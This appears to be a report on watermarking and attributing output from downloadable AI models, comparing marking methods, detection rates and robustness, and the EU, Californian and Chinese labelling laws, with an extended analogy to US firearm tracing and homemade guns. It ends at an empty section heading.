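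In a test on 500 news passages of 200 tokens each, at a 1% false-positive rate, MarkTune's detector caught 96.4% of texts from Qwen3-4B and 98.2% from Llama 2 7B, compared with 78.8% and 71.2% for GaussMark. Google's SynthID, which works only if the watermarker controls the software that runs the model, caught 98.6% and 99.4%. When another program paraphrased the Qwen texts, MarkTune's detection rate fell to 85.2% after light paraphrasing and 25.4% after heavy paraphrasing, while SynthID's fell to 57.6% and 7.4%.

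Another approach, distillation, trains the released model to imitate a private copy that uses a word-picking watermark. The imitation is imperfect, so the detector looks for a rule that the released model has only partly learned. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenMark, a method that avoids this problem by training the marking rule and the model together, so that the rule uses patterns the model can learn. The method is also designed to help the mark withstand later changes to the weights. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenMark caught 92% of 200-token texts, and the model's accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell by less than half a percentage point.

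These figures are for models unaltered since release, but users of open-weight models often fine-tune them (train them a little more on a specialised task) and routinely quantize them to fit a home computer. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their marked Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems and allowed a 5% false-positive rate. The detector flagged 70% of marked texts after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods. At 1,500 steps, it is about seven times as likely to flag a marked text as an unmarked one, but on the unaltered model, at the stricter 1% setting, it is about 90 times as likely.

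Quantization reduced detection far less. At a 1% false-positive rate, one 4-bit version of the same model still had a true-positive rate of 0.91, and another had 0.79.

OpenStamp, which Bakshi and colleagues published in August 2026, changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into scores for each token. Like the word-picking scheme, it gives bonuses to marked tokens, but it chooses among a fixed number of marked lists according to the meaning of the preceding text. Paraphrasing therefore tends to leave the choice of list unchanged. To test a text, the developer calculates how much more probable it is under the marked model than under the original. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B at a 1% false-positive rate, and also includes a method by Christ and colleagues that builds a fixed set of preferences for certain tokens into the last layer.

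| Method | Unaltered | 4-bit quantization | Fine-tuned on instructions, writing news | Fine-tuned on instructions, following instructions | Text paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 30.1% | 55.0% |
| Distilled word-picking watermark | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% | 60.2% |
| Christ and colleagues | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% | 72.4% |
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% | 90.7% |

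The fourth column is the most relevant to misuse, because people mostly use chatbots by giving them instructions. After fine-tuning, all four watermarks were still strong in news articles but weakened when the model did the kind of task it had just been trained for. In a longer test with up to 2,500 steps of more training on web text, all the watermarks faded, and OpenStamp's faded least.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues measured a detection rate of 71.2% for GaussMark on Llama 2 7B, whereas Bakshi and colleagues measured 84.6% on the same model with the same text length and false-positive rate. Whoever runs the test chooses the strength of the random numbers and other settings, and each team is comparing its own method with a rival's. Most of the tests also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the best models people now run at home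 have about 27 billion.

Developers have to add these marks before release. OpenStamp's detector relies on the original weights staying private, so, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge, it can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. A developer can still mark its next model, and some laws now push developers to do so, but anyone who prefers an unmarked model can keep using an older one.

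The detector is usually private as well. OpenStamp suggests that the developer offer detection as an online service, so the police, a newspaper or a fraud victim would have to send the text to the developer and trust the answer. Unlike GaussMark and MarkTune, OpenStamp also has no fixed false-positive rate that holds for every kind of human writing, which would be a problem in court.

### Marks in images

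Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. A developer can add a watermark at several points in this process. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) describes adding one during the steps, by steering the image towards a result that a watermark detector will recognise. This needs no retraining, but a local user can leave it out because, as with text, the steering is in the software.

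Other researchers train the mark into the image model. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) first trains a pair of networks to hide a message in pictures and recover it even after common image processing. It then fine-tunes the image model to draw the resulting pattern itself when the prompt contains special tokens, so the mark still depends on the prompt. Xue and colleagues applied a different method to a model that builds pictures out of tokens, much as a language model builds sentences. The detector caught 90% of the model's pictures at a 1% false-positive rate, and image quality worsened by 4.6% on a standard measure.

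The most precise results identify users as well as models. *CLaW* (2026) hides a 48-bit code in each picture, with a different code for each user. In a simulation with a million registered users, the system counted a match when at least 44 of the 48 bits agreed. It matched 98.5% of marked pictures to the right user and wrongly matched 0.05% of unmarked pictures to someone. Chance alone would produce a similar rate of false matches, roughly 0.08%, because a random string agrees with any one user's code in at least 44 places about 0.76 times in a billion, and there are a million codes to compare. Requiring 45 matching bits cut the false matches to 0.01% and the correct ones to 97.3%.

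*TRACEMARK* (2026) does something similar for a picture-editing service with up to 500 users. It aims to link an edited image to the service's records of who requested it, after the image has spread and lost its metadata. Both systems depend on someone who knows the users and assigns them codes. A hosted service can do this because it generates each picture for a known account, so the watermark can link the picture to the service's output log. A person running the model at home has no account, and nobody assigns them a code.

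### Detection and model attribution without a mark

Since most text from local models has no watermark, investigators may have to rely on detectors that look for features AI writing tends to have. Some detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the text is, because AI text tends to contain fewer surprising words than human text.

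Detectors of AI-written text have improved a great deal. OpenAI's own classifier, released in January 2023, caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it that July. In 2024, "Spotting LLMs with Binoculars" reported a method that caught more than 90% of text from ChatGPT while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several commercial detectors and an older open-source one. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on either AI or human text, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human passages.

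Average error rates can hide much higher rates for particular groups. In 2023, researchers at Stanford ran seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students taking a language exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. The students used a smaller vocabulary and more predictable phrasing, which the detectors treated as signs of AI text. More recent detectors may have corrected this. However, published error rates mostly describe popular models used in the ordinary way, and someone who runs a local model can fine-tune it to write in a style that no detector has encountered.

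Even small error rates matter when a detector checks a lot of text. Suppose 2% of a million messages come from AI, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. It will correctly flag 18,000 messages and wrongly flag 9,800, so more than a third of its alerts will be false. Many honest employees now write their emails with AI, so even a correct alert on the finance director's urgent request for payment would not show that the request was fraudulent.

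Software can also be used to guess which model wrote an unmarked text, because models have recurring patterns of wording. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the classifier only had to choose among those five. An investigator with an anonymous email doesn't have a short list, and model hubs offer a huge number of fine-tuned variants, many of which descend from the same few originals and share their patterns.

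Identifying a model is easier with access to the model itself. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work on fingerprinting, which recognises a model by its answers to specially written inputs or by features of its weights. Fingerprinting could show that a company is secretly running somebody else's model, or which model is on a seized laptop, but it can't identify the model that wrote an email from the email alone.

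### Why a mark leads to the model and not to the person

If every open-weight model carried a mark that survived fine-tuning and paraphrasing, an investigator could take a fraudulent email to the developers, and one of them would recognise its own mark. The marks are distinctive enough for this. Xue and colleagues marked three models independently and ran each model's detector on the output of all three. Each detector flagged between 90.9% and 92.2% of its own model's texts and between 0.4% and 1.3% of the others'.

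But everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights with the same mark, so the investigator still has to consider all of its users, as with the threatening letter in the earlier example. A better detector wouldn't help, because the mark contains no information about the user. In their threat model, Xue and colleagues aim only for "model-level provenance", and GaussMark, MarkTune and OpenStamp also give each released model a single key.

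A mark of this kind can still be useful once the police have a suspect. If the email carries a particular model's mark and the suspect's laptop contains that model, the match supports the case. The fewer people use the model, the stronger the evidence. A match with the most popular model on a hub would mean little, but a match with a fine-tuned version that a few hundred people have downloaded could mean a great deal, if its mark differed from the original's. The mark is also useful for purposes that don't require identifying a person, such as letting a social network label AI-generated posts or showing a developer how people misuse its model.

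### A different mark in every copy

To identify a user, a developer would have to put a different mark in each copy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CLMTracing*, do this for models that write computer code. They train each user's copy to respond to a secret, meaningless input with a nonsense word unique to that user. This takes fewer than 100 training examples per copy, compared with more than 200,000 for an earlier method, so a developer could feasibly repeat it for many users. It changes only a small share of the weights, chosen to keep the model's performance close to the original.

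In tests on three code models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, the marked copies gave the right nonsense word every time. After further training on ordinary data, 50% to 100% of the marks remained, depending on the model, the data and how the researchers chose the weights. One surviving mark is enough to identify a marked model, because no unmarked model would produce that word. Zhang and colleagues warn that more advanced attacks could still defeat the method.

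However, CLMTracing identifies a copy of the model, not its output. Investigators have to send the secret input to the suspected model and read the answer. If someone puts a licensed model online without permission, the developer can query the service and find out whose copy it is. The fraudulent email contains neither the secret input nor the nonsense word, so CLMTracing could not trace it.

Tracing the email to one person would require a mark in the weights that is different for each user's copy. GaussMark could in principle do this, since the developer could draw new random numbers as the key for every download. Zhao and colleagues found that text with one key triggers the detector for another only about as often as the chosen false-positive rate allows. The slow part of the test, calculating how the weights would have to shift, doesn't depend on the key, so the developer would do it once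 per text and then compare the result with each user's key.

With a million registered copies, each with its own key, a 1% false-positive rate would match a single email to about 10,000 innocent people. To reduce the chance of any false match to 1%, the developer would have to set the false-positive rate for each key at one in 100 million, which raises the required z from 2.3 to about 5.6. In the word-picking example, where 45% of tokens were marked, the text would have to be about 150 tokens long instead of 25. A long report would be enough, but an email asking for an urgent payment might not be. If fine-tuning weakened the mark, the text would have to be even longer.

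A hub now sends everybody the same file, and users can check its hash to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. Under this scheme, each user's file would have a different hash. Much of the file could stay the same, since OpenStamp changes only the last layer and GaussMark only part of the weights, but the hub would have to prepare and record the rest for each person. The hub would also need identity checks like those of the hosted services. Zhang and colleagues point out that Meta already asks people to identify themselves before downloading its Llama models. Even with a verified name, the mark would identify the person who downloaded the file, and that person might have passed it on. The scheme also wouldn't affect people who use the unmarked models that are already public.

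Per-copy marks are more practical when a developer supplies a model to a limited number of companies under contract, because the developer knows who the licensees are, can sue them, and has never published an unmarked version. The *Plug-and-Play* method, designed for this case, trains a set of small add-ons once and merges a different combination into each licensee's copy, so a new licensee requires no retraining. If a copy leaks, the developer can examine it to find out which licensee it came from. The combinations follow a Tardos code, a mathematical design meant to keep at least one culprit identifiable even when several licensees pool their copies.

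## Marking laws and downloadable models

Few customers ask for a watermark, so developers have little commercial reason to add one. The European Union, California and China now require companies to mark AI-generated content. Legislators wrote all three laws mainly for companies that run a service, and the laws differ in how they treat downloadable models. The table shows the rules as of December 5, 2026.

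| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Article 50 of the AI Act | AI Transparency Act (SB 942), amended by AB 853 | Measures for labelling AI-generated content |
| Who must mark | Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users, for images, audio and video | Anyone who offers AI generation to the public |
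| Start date | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026; January 1, 2027 for model hubs and large platforms; January 1, 2028 for new cameras and phones | September 1, 2025 |
| Person running a model at home | No duty for personal use | No duty to mark, but licence terms may apply | No duty until they publish the content online |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation | Depends on other laws |

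### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives older systems extra time to comply. It also postponed until December 2027 the logging duties for uses such as screening job applicants.

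Providers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary document published in June 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final Code requires signed and timestamped metadata, and a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. That is roughly 150 English words, and a fraudulent email asking for an urgent payment is often shorter, so a hosted provider could follow the Code exactly and leave the email without a watermark.

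The first draft of the Code also required providers to log outputs where necessary, or to keep fingerprints of them (short codes that let a provider recognise its own output later). The final version makes both optional, so an investigator can't count on finding either.

In its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that the EU marking duty concerns the artificial origin of content, not its creator, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. An image service that hid a different code in each user's pictures, as in the CLaW experiment, would need a separate justification under data protection law.

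The AI Act exempts open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. An open-source developer must therefore mark output if the published software counts as an AI system. The Commission considers a model by itself not to be an AI system, so developers who publish only a model, or another component that isn't a complete system, have no duty under Article 50. The Commission still encourages them to build in marks where feasible.

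A home user typically downloads the weights from a hub and a program such as llama.cpp from somewhere else, then combines them into a working system. Neither download can generate anything without the other, so on the Commission's reading it seems that neither publisher has to add a mark.

Someone who installs two downloads does not become the provider, because a provider must have developed the system, or had someone develop it, and have put their own name on it. One could argue otherwise, since the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", and the exemption for personal use removes only the duties of deployers, the people and organisations that use a system. Even if the user did count as the provider, no authority would know about the installation.

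The rules differ when a company supplies the model and the software together. A commercial app that combines a model with a chat window is an AI system even if it is free and runs offline, so its maker must mark the output. A company that builds a customer chatbot on an open-weight model has the same duty. A hobbyist who gives away a similar app may not, because the Act counts an app as supplied to the market only when it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

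Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media are exempt. The exemption ends when someone regularly makes money from doing so. A habitual fraudster who clones finance directors' voices would therefore have to label the recordings as AI-generated, but is unlikely to comply.

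*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) also describes a ban, in force since December 2, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break it by releasing a system that easily produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. This includes releasing it as an open-source download. A private person who uses the system at home is not a deployer under the Act, so a prosecutor would have to rely on criminal law.

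Marks built into the models could still reach home users. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may rely on a mark that the model already adds, so it has a reason to choose a marked model. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the Code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training. The Commission's guidelines encourage this but do not require it.

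The Commission, however, expects providers to move to publicly available detectors, ideally ones people can run on their own devices, and accepts a provider's private detector only until common standards exist. This is an obstacle for most of the weight-embedded watermarks described earlier, because their detectors are private and publishing them would help people remove the marks.

### California

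California's AI Transparency Act applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. According to the legal site LexBlog, it covers only images, video and audio, so it would not apply to the fraudulent email. Covered providers must offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. They must also embed a hidden disclosure containing the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

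The identifier could help an investigator, because a provider that stores it in its output log can match a picture to an account. The public detection tool may not reveal personal information, so the investigator would still need to make a legal demand to the company for the match.

The Act relies on licences to control copies of a system. A covered provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to embed the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer embed the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

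Requiring a provider to revoke the licence of anyone who removes the marking step can work between companies, because the provider knows its licensees, can often cut off their access, and can sue those who ignore a revocation. With a downloaded model, the provider usually can't tell that someone has removed the step, and revoking the licence doesn't delete the file. The requirement also conflicts with common open-source licences. Under Apache 2.0, which many developers use for open-weight models, a developer can't withdraw a user's copyright permissions for disabling a watermark. It is also unclear how a developer should count the monthly users of a model that runs on private computers, since it can see downloads at most.

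Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853 in October 2025. The bill delayed the California AI Transparency Act's original duties from January to August 2026 and added duties for three other groups, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025).

Model hubs are the most important of these for local generation. From January 1, 2027, a site that lets Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system may not knowingly offer one that lacks the required disclosures, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 853*. This is the only one of the three laws that clearly places a marking duty on the sites where home users get models.

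The rule's effect will depend on how courts and the attorney general read it. On a strict reading, a hub could not knowingly offer a model unless the mark was built into its weights, which would rule out many current image generators. A hub could argue that a model from a developer with fewer than a million users meets the Act's requirements without a mark, because such a developer has no duty to add disclosures. Since the rule covers only hubs that act knowingly, they also have little reason to test the models they store. Even under the strict reading, people could download unmarked models from a site that ignores California law.

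From January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* also requires large online platforms, including social networks, messaging services and search engines, to check content for provenance data in widely adopted formats. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* explains that a platform must make this information easy to find and name the AI system or camera involved. If a picture was made with a home model and never had such data, it would appear without any notice.

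From 2028, manufacturers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must make new devices embed hidden disclosures by default in what they record. This extends the signing of real photographs to the mass market. The rule will take years to have much effect because it covers only devices first produced for sale in the state from that year, and people will keep using older ones.

### China

China's measures require AI services to add two labels. One is visible or audible, such as the letters "AI" on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. The other is metadata that identifies the service and gives the content a number. The accompanying technical standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, defines service providers to include individuals as well as organisations. Someone who let the public use a model running on a home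 computer would therefore have to add the labels.

A developer that only publishes model weights doesn't provide a generation service, so the marking duty seems to fall on whoever builds a service with them. Conventus Law notes that the 2024 draft expressly exempted organisations that develop or use the technology without serving the public in China.

China is the only one of the three that imposes a duty on private individuals who share AI content. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that people who publish AI-generated content through online services must declare it and use the platform's labelling tools. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. A person who generates a picture at home has no duty to declare it while it stays on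 the computer, but must do so when posting it.

OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes how platforms check what people post and sort AI content into three groups. If the file's metadata contains the hidden label, the platform marks the content as AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. The platform also writes its own name and the result into the metadata.

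Locally generated content often has no hidden label, so a dishonest uploader will be caught only if the platform notices something suspicious. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, explains that the rules don't require detection. To limit costs, the rules also have the metadata name only the most recent platform, so an investigator can't use it to trace a picture through several reposts to the first uploader.

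China requires app stores to ask developers whether their apps generate AI content and to review how those apps label it, according to Bird & Bird's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*. This requirement could reach phone apps that run a model locally, because the store checks the app before anyone installs it. It would not affect a PC user who downloads a program from its developer's website.

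The rule most relevant to user attribution concerns content without a visible label. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains that a service may supply such content at a user's request if it first makes the user's labelling duties clear in a user agreement. The service must then keep relevant logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. Other Chinese rules require these services to verify their users' real identities, so the logs should make it possible to trace the content to a named person.

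The six-month retention period is much longer than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API logs, and the rule applies specifically to users who ask for content with no visible label. It has no effect on someone running a local model, who can produce unlabelled content without asking a provider.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

In the EU, national authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

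Regulators have had little time to bring a case. Services launched before August 2026 did not have to mark their output until December 2, three days before the date of the table above. Before deciding on a fine, the AI Office must also send the company its preliminary findings, and the company can offer binding commitments instead.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives California's penalty as $5,000 per violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, and each day a provider breaks the law counts as a separate violation. A provider that failed to mark its output for a year would therefore face about $1.8 million if the court counted only days, which a large AI company could easily afford. A licensee who keeps using a system after losing the licence faces a court order and legal costs. The hub and platform duties do not take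 effect until January.

China's measures have no scale of fines, and the authorities punish violations under existing laws. The Cyberspace Administration often enforces its rules through campaigns. In June 2025, before the measures took effect, it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, which included missing labels among its targets, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The official quoted by Geopolitechs said that the major platforms had since complied quickly and that labelling had grown rapidly. This is the regulator's own account, and we can't tell from it how much unlabelled content gets through.

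### Do these laws bind only cooperative developers?

Critics argue that marking laws affect only developers who are willing to comply. A developer who refuses can publish weights anonymously or from a country with no such law, and users can keep older models that have no mark. California's law leaves out text, the EU's Code leaves out short text, and EU law leaves out models published without a complete system. People who want to hide where an output came from have the most reason to use these gaps.

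Supporters reply that most people never change the default settings, so marking by the main services would cover most AI content. Large developers are starting to mark their output. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it will mark Claude's text. If most AI content carried a mark, a missing mark would also be useful evidence that content was not AI-generated.

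Suppose 30% of the pictures on a social network are AI-generated. If none of them carry a mark, any picture has a 30% chance of being AI-generated. If 90% of the AI pictures carry a detectable mark, then out of every 100 pictures, 3 are unmarked AI pictures and 70 are genuine. The chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated falls to 3 in 73, or about 4%.

Marks help much less with pictures made to deceive. Suppose an investigator thinks a suspicious picture is equally likely to be fake or genuine, and only 20% of people who make such fakes leave the mark in. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that the picture is fake only from 50% to 44%. Marks are therefore useful to a social network that wants to label ordinary AI pictures, but give little help to an investigator with one suspicious file.

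These percentages are only illustrations, and there is little evidence about the real ones. In 2025, before the EU and Californian duties began, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Later researchers can use this result as a baseline for testing whether the laws worked. Because the study counted generators rather than pictures, it can't show what share of AI images in circulation are marked.

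Some evidence suggests that people who want to deceive still use services that could mark their output. The propagandists and hackers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's misuse reports used hosted accounts even though they could have downloaded open-weight models, and the official in the Takaichi case apparently had access to both. But each company sees mainly its own customers, so their reports can't show how many others used only local models.

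People may also mistake a missing mark for evidence that content is authentic. In experiments published in 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and found that readers became more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. If the same happens with AI labels, an unlabeled fake from a local model could become more convincing because the pictures around it carry labels.

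## Firearm tracing and the rise of home-made guns without serial numbers

Laws requiring marks on AI content are too new to show how well compulsory marks work, but American law has required manufacturers to put serial numbers on the guns they sell since 1968. Police now use these numbers hundreds of thousands of times a year. Companies later began selling kits for building working guns at home without serial numbers. Regulators responded by applying the rules for finished guns to the parts, and both gun owners and gun control groups have challenged them in court.

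### How police trace a gun

When police find a pistol at the scene of a shooting, an officer can send its maker, model, calibre and serial number to the National Tracing Center, a branch of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The maker's name matters because two companies can use the same serial number. Congress has forbidden a national register of gun owners, so the center's staff reconstruct the gun's route through the businesses that sold it.

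Tracers start by asking the manufacturer, or the importer if the gun came from abroad, which distributor bought it. The distributor's records show which shop took delivery. The shop has a log of every gun that came in and went out. For each sale it also has a federal form, Form 4473, on which the buyer gave a name, an address and details of an identity document. The trace usually ends with this buyer, the first member of the public to own the gun. Federal law gives each licensed business 24 hours to answer a trace request.

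Each business keeps only its own records, so the chain would break whenever one closed. The law therefore requires dealers who go out of business to send their sale records to ATF within 30 days. According to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, staff used those records to complete 46% of the 1.28 million trace requests they received in 2022 and 2023.

Of the 515,121 guns that police recovered in 2023 and submitted for tracing, 79.8% were traced to a buyer, up from 74.7% in 2017. A trace can fail because someone has ground off the serial number, the gun is too old to have one, or a record is missing.

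The buyer is often not the person police are looking for. Among the guns from 2022 and 2023 that ATF traced to a buyer, police had found 13% with that buyer and 56% with somebody else, and the other 31% had no known possessor. Including failed traces, only about one trace in ten led directly to the person who had the gun. The buyer may have sold it privately, which in many states leaves no record, or a thief may have taken it. Some buyers are "straw purchasers", who illegally buy a gun for someone else, often a person who could not pass a background check.

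Even so, police can interview the buyer, and many traces together can reveal traffickers. ATF treats a gap of less than three years between a gun's sale and its recovery as a possible sign of illegal trafficking, and the median gap in 2023 was 2.9 years. Almost 10% of the guns ATF traced to a buyer that year came from a purchase of several guns at once. Investigators can look for buyers and shops that appear repeatedly in traces, but a gun without a serial number never shows up in these patterns.

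### Why the law follows one part

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, shortly after the assassinations of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court's leading decision on homemade guns, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress thought existing controls let criminals get largely untraceable guns too easily, often through the mail. The Act requires companies that make, import or sell guns to hold a federal licence and keep sale records. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on each gun. A 1993 law added background checks on buyers.

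A gun has dozens of parts, and owners replace many of them. The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered any part of a firearm, but the Senate committee that examined the 1968 bill thought it impractical to control every small part. The new Act therefore singled out the frame or receiver, which houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. "Frame" usually refers to handguns and "receiver" to rifles and shotguns. US law treats this part as a firearm in its own right, even when a shop sells it separately.

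It was sensible to attach the records to the frame or receiver, because a gun cannot work without it and owners rarely replace it. One serial number can therefore identify a gun even after its owner has changed the barrel and trigger. Those other parts require no paperwork, and anyone can order them by post.

The choice assumes that only companies make frames. The Act has never required people who make a gun for their own use to put a serial number on it. This hardly mattered in 1968 because, as ATF later explained, the equipment, materials and designs cost too much for individuals to make guns practically or reliably. The Act also did not specify how much work turns a piece of metal or plastic into a frame.

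### Kits and unfinished frames

Some companies sold nearly finished frames and argued that these did not yet count as frames. The industry called them "80 percent" frames or receivers, although the law has no such percentage. Because the other parts were already unregulated, a company could sell everything needed for a pistol in one box and claim that the box contained no firearm. On that view, the seller didn't need a licence, a record of the sale or a serial number on any part, and the buyer didn't need a background check.

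The best-known example was the "Buy Build Shoot" kit from Polymer80, a Nevada company that was once the largest manufacturer of such kits. It contained all the components of a semi-automatic pistol, which a buyer could assemble in about 20 minutes with common tools. Other kits lacked essential parts or required expert skills and uncommon equipment.

Many buyers were hobbyists, but kits also appealed to people who could not legally buy a gun. ATF links guns made from kits to two shootings in September 2018, one at a workplace in Middleton, Wisconsin, and one aimed at a border patrol agent in San Diego.

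An officer who finds a homemade pistol built from a kit has no serial number to send to the tracing center, so the center can't start a trace by contacting the manufacturer. The company that sold the kit may still have the customer's name and card payment, but nothing on the pistol connects it to that order. Even if the officer recognises the brand of the frame, thousands of people may have bought the same one.

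### What the recovery figures show

Police can still report homemade guns to ATF. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*, published in January 2025, explains that a "trace" of such a gun only records that police recovered it. The table below gives the number of these reports each year. The third column shows how many were for conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. ATF counts these devices as privately made firearms. The last two columns are calculated from ATF's figures.

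| Year | Privately made firearms reported | Conversion devices among them | Remainder | Share of all traced guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | No figure | No figure | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | No figure | No figure | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 | 5.3% |

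Reports of homemade guns rose almost seventeenfold in six years. ATF attributes the increase both to more guns and to police getting better at recognising and reporting them. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and many officers had to learn what a homemade gun looks like. ATF believes the total is still incomplete because police hold many more of these guns that they have never reported. In August 2024 ATF made its online system easier to use for these reports, so a rise in later figures might partly reflect that change.

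North Dakota shows how uneven the reporting can be. It reported 17 privately made firearms in the five years to 2021 and 998, almost all of them conversion devices, in the next two years. In a state with under a million people, one large seizure or one agency sending in a backlog seems more likely than a thousand separate incidents.

The total rose by 1% in 2023, but without conversion devices it fell by about 11%. The second figure is approximate, because police seem to have entered some devices under other headings. ATF's breakdown by type lists 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices for 2022 and 2023, while its separate count of conversion devices alone is 8,740. Still, the number of homemade guns in the ordinary sense may have started to fall while the total was still rising.

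Between 2017 and 2023, ATF linked the guns to 1,692 homicides and attempted homicides and 4,106 other violent crimes. Many of the reports did not involve violence, and most of those came from cases such as illegal possession, or from guns that police had found or were still investigating.

The government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace home-made guns without serial numbers had been "almost entirely futile". ATF's report does not give the share of these guns that led to a buyer. Among all traced guns, the share is about four in five.

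But police often know who had the gun. ATF has the possessor's age for 75% of the homemade guns in its data, mostly because officers took the gun from someone. The missing information is where that person got it, which investigators can sometimes find out by other means, as they did in Ohio in 2022. Police in Columbus were looking into extremism among current and former members of the Ohio National Guard when social media posts led them to two men who were making and selling guns. Investigators found several guns and a 3D printer when they searched one man's home. He told them that he had sold at least four complete guns, and at least six receivers through a mutual acquaintance. The other man went to prison for 71 months.

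### The 2022 rule

ATF responded with a rule that reinterpreted two terms in the 1968 Act, "firearm" and "frame or receiver". The rule took effect on August 24, 2022.

Under the rule, a parts kit is a firearm if it is designed to become a working gun or if someone can readily turn it into one. A partly complete frame or receiver counts as a frame or receiver by the same test. Companies that sell these products must, like other gun sellers, get a licence, add serial numbers, check buyers' backgrounds and keep records. ATF uses eight factors to decide what "readily" means, including the time, skill, equipment and expense required. An unfinished piece counts only once it is clearly identifiable as part of a weapon, so a raw casting or block of material does not count.

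Under the rule, people can still make a gun for their own use without a serial number, unless their state forbids it. If a homemade gun later reaches a licensed dealer, perhaps because the owner pawns it, the dealer must add a serial number when taking it into stock, according to ATF. The gun can be traced from then on, although the trace would lead to the dealer's records rather than to its maker.

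The rule also required dealers to keep sale records for as long as they stayed in business. Previously, they could destroy them after 20 years. ATF has since proposed returning to a fixed period of 20 or 30 years and applying a similar limit to the records it holds from closed dealers, according to the law firm Wiley's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*. The median gap between a gun's sale and its recovery is about three years, so a 20-year limit would affect few traces, mostly those of old guns.

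### The statutory challenge

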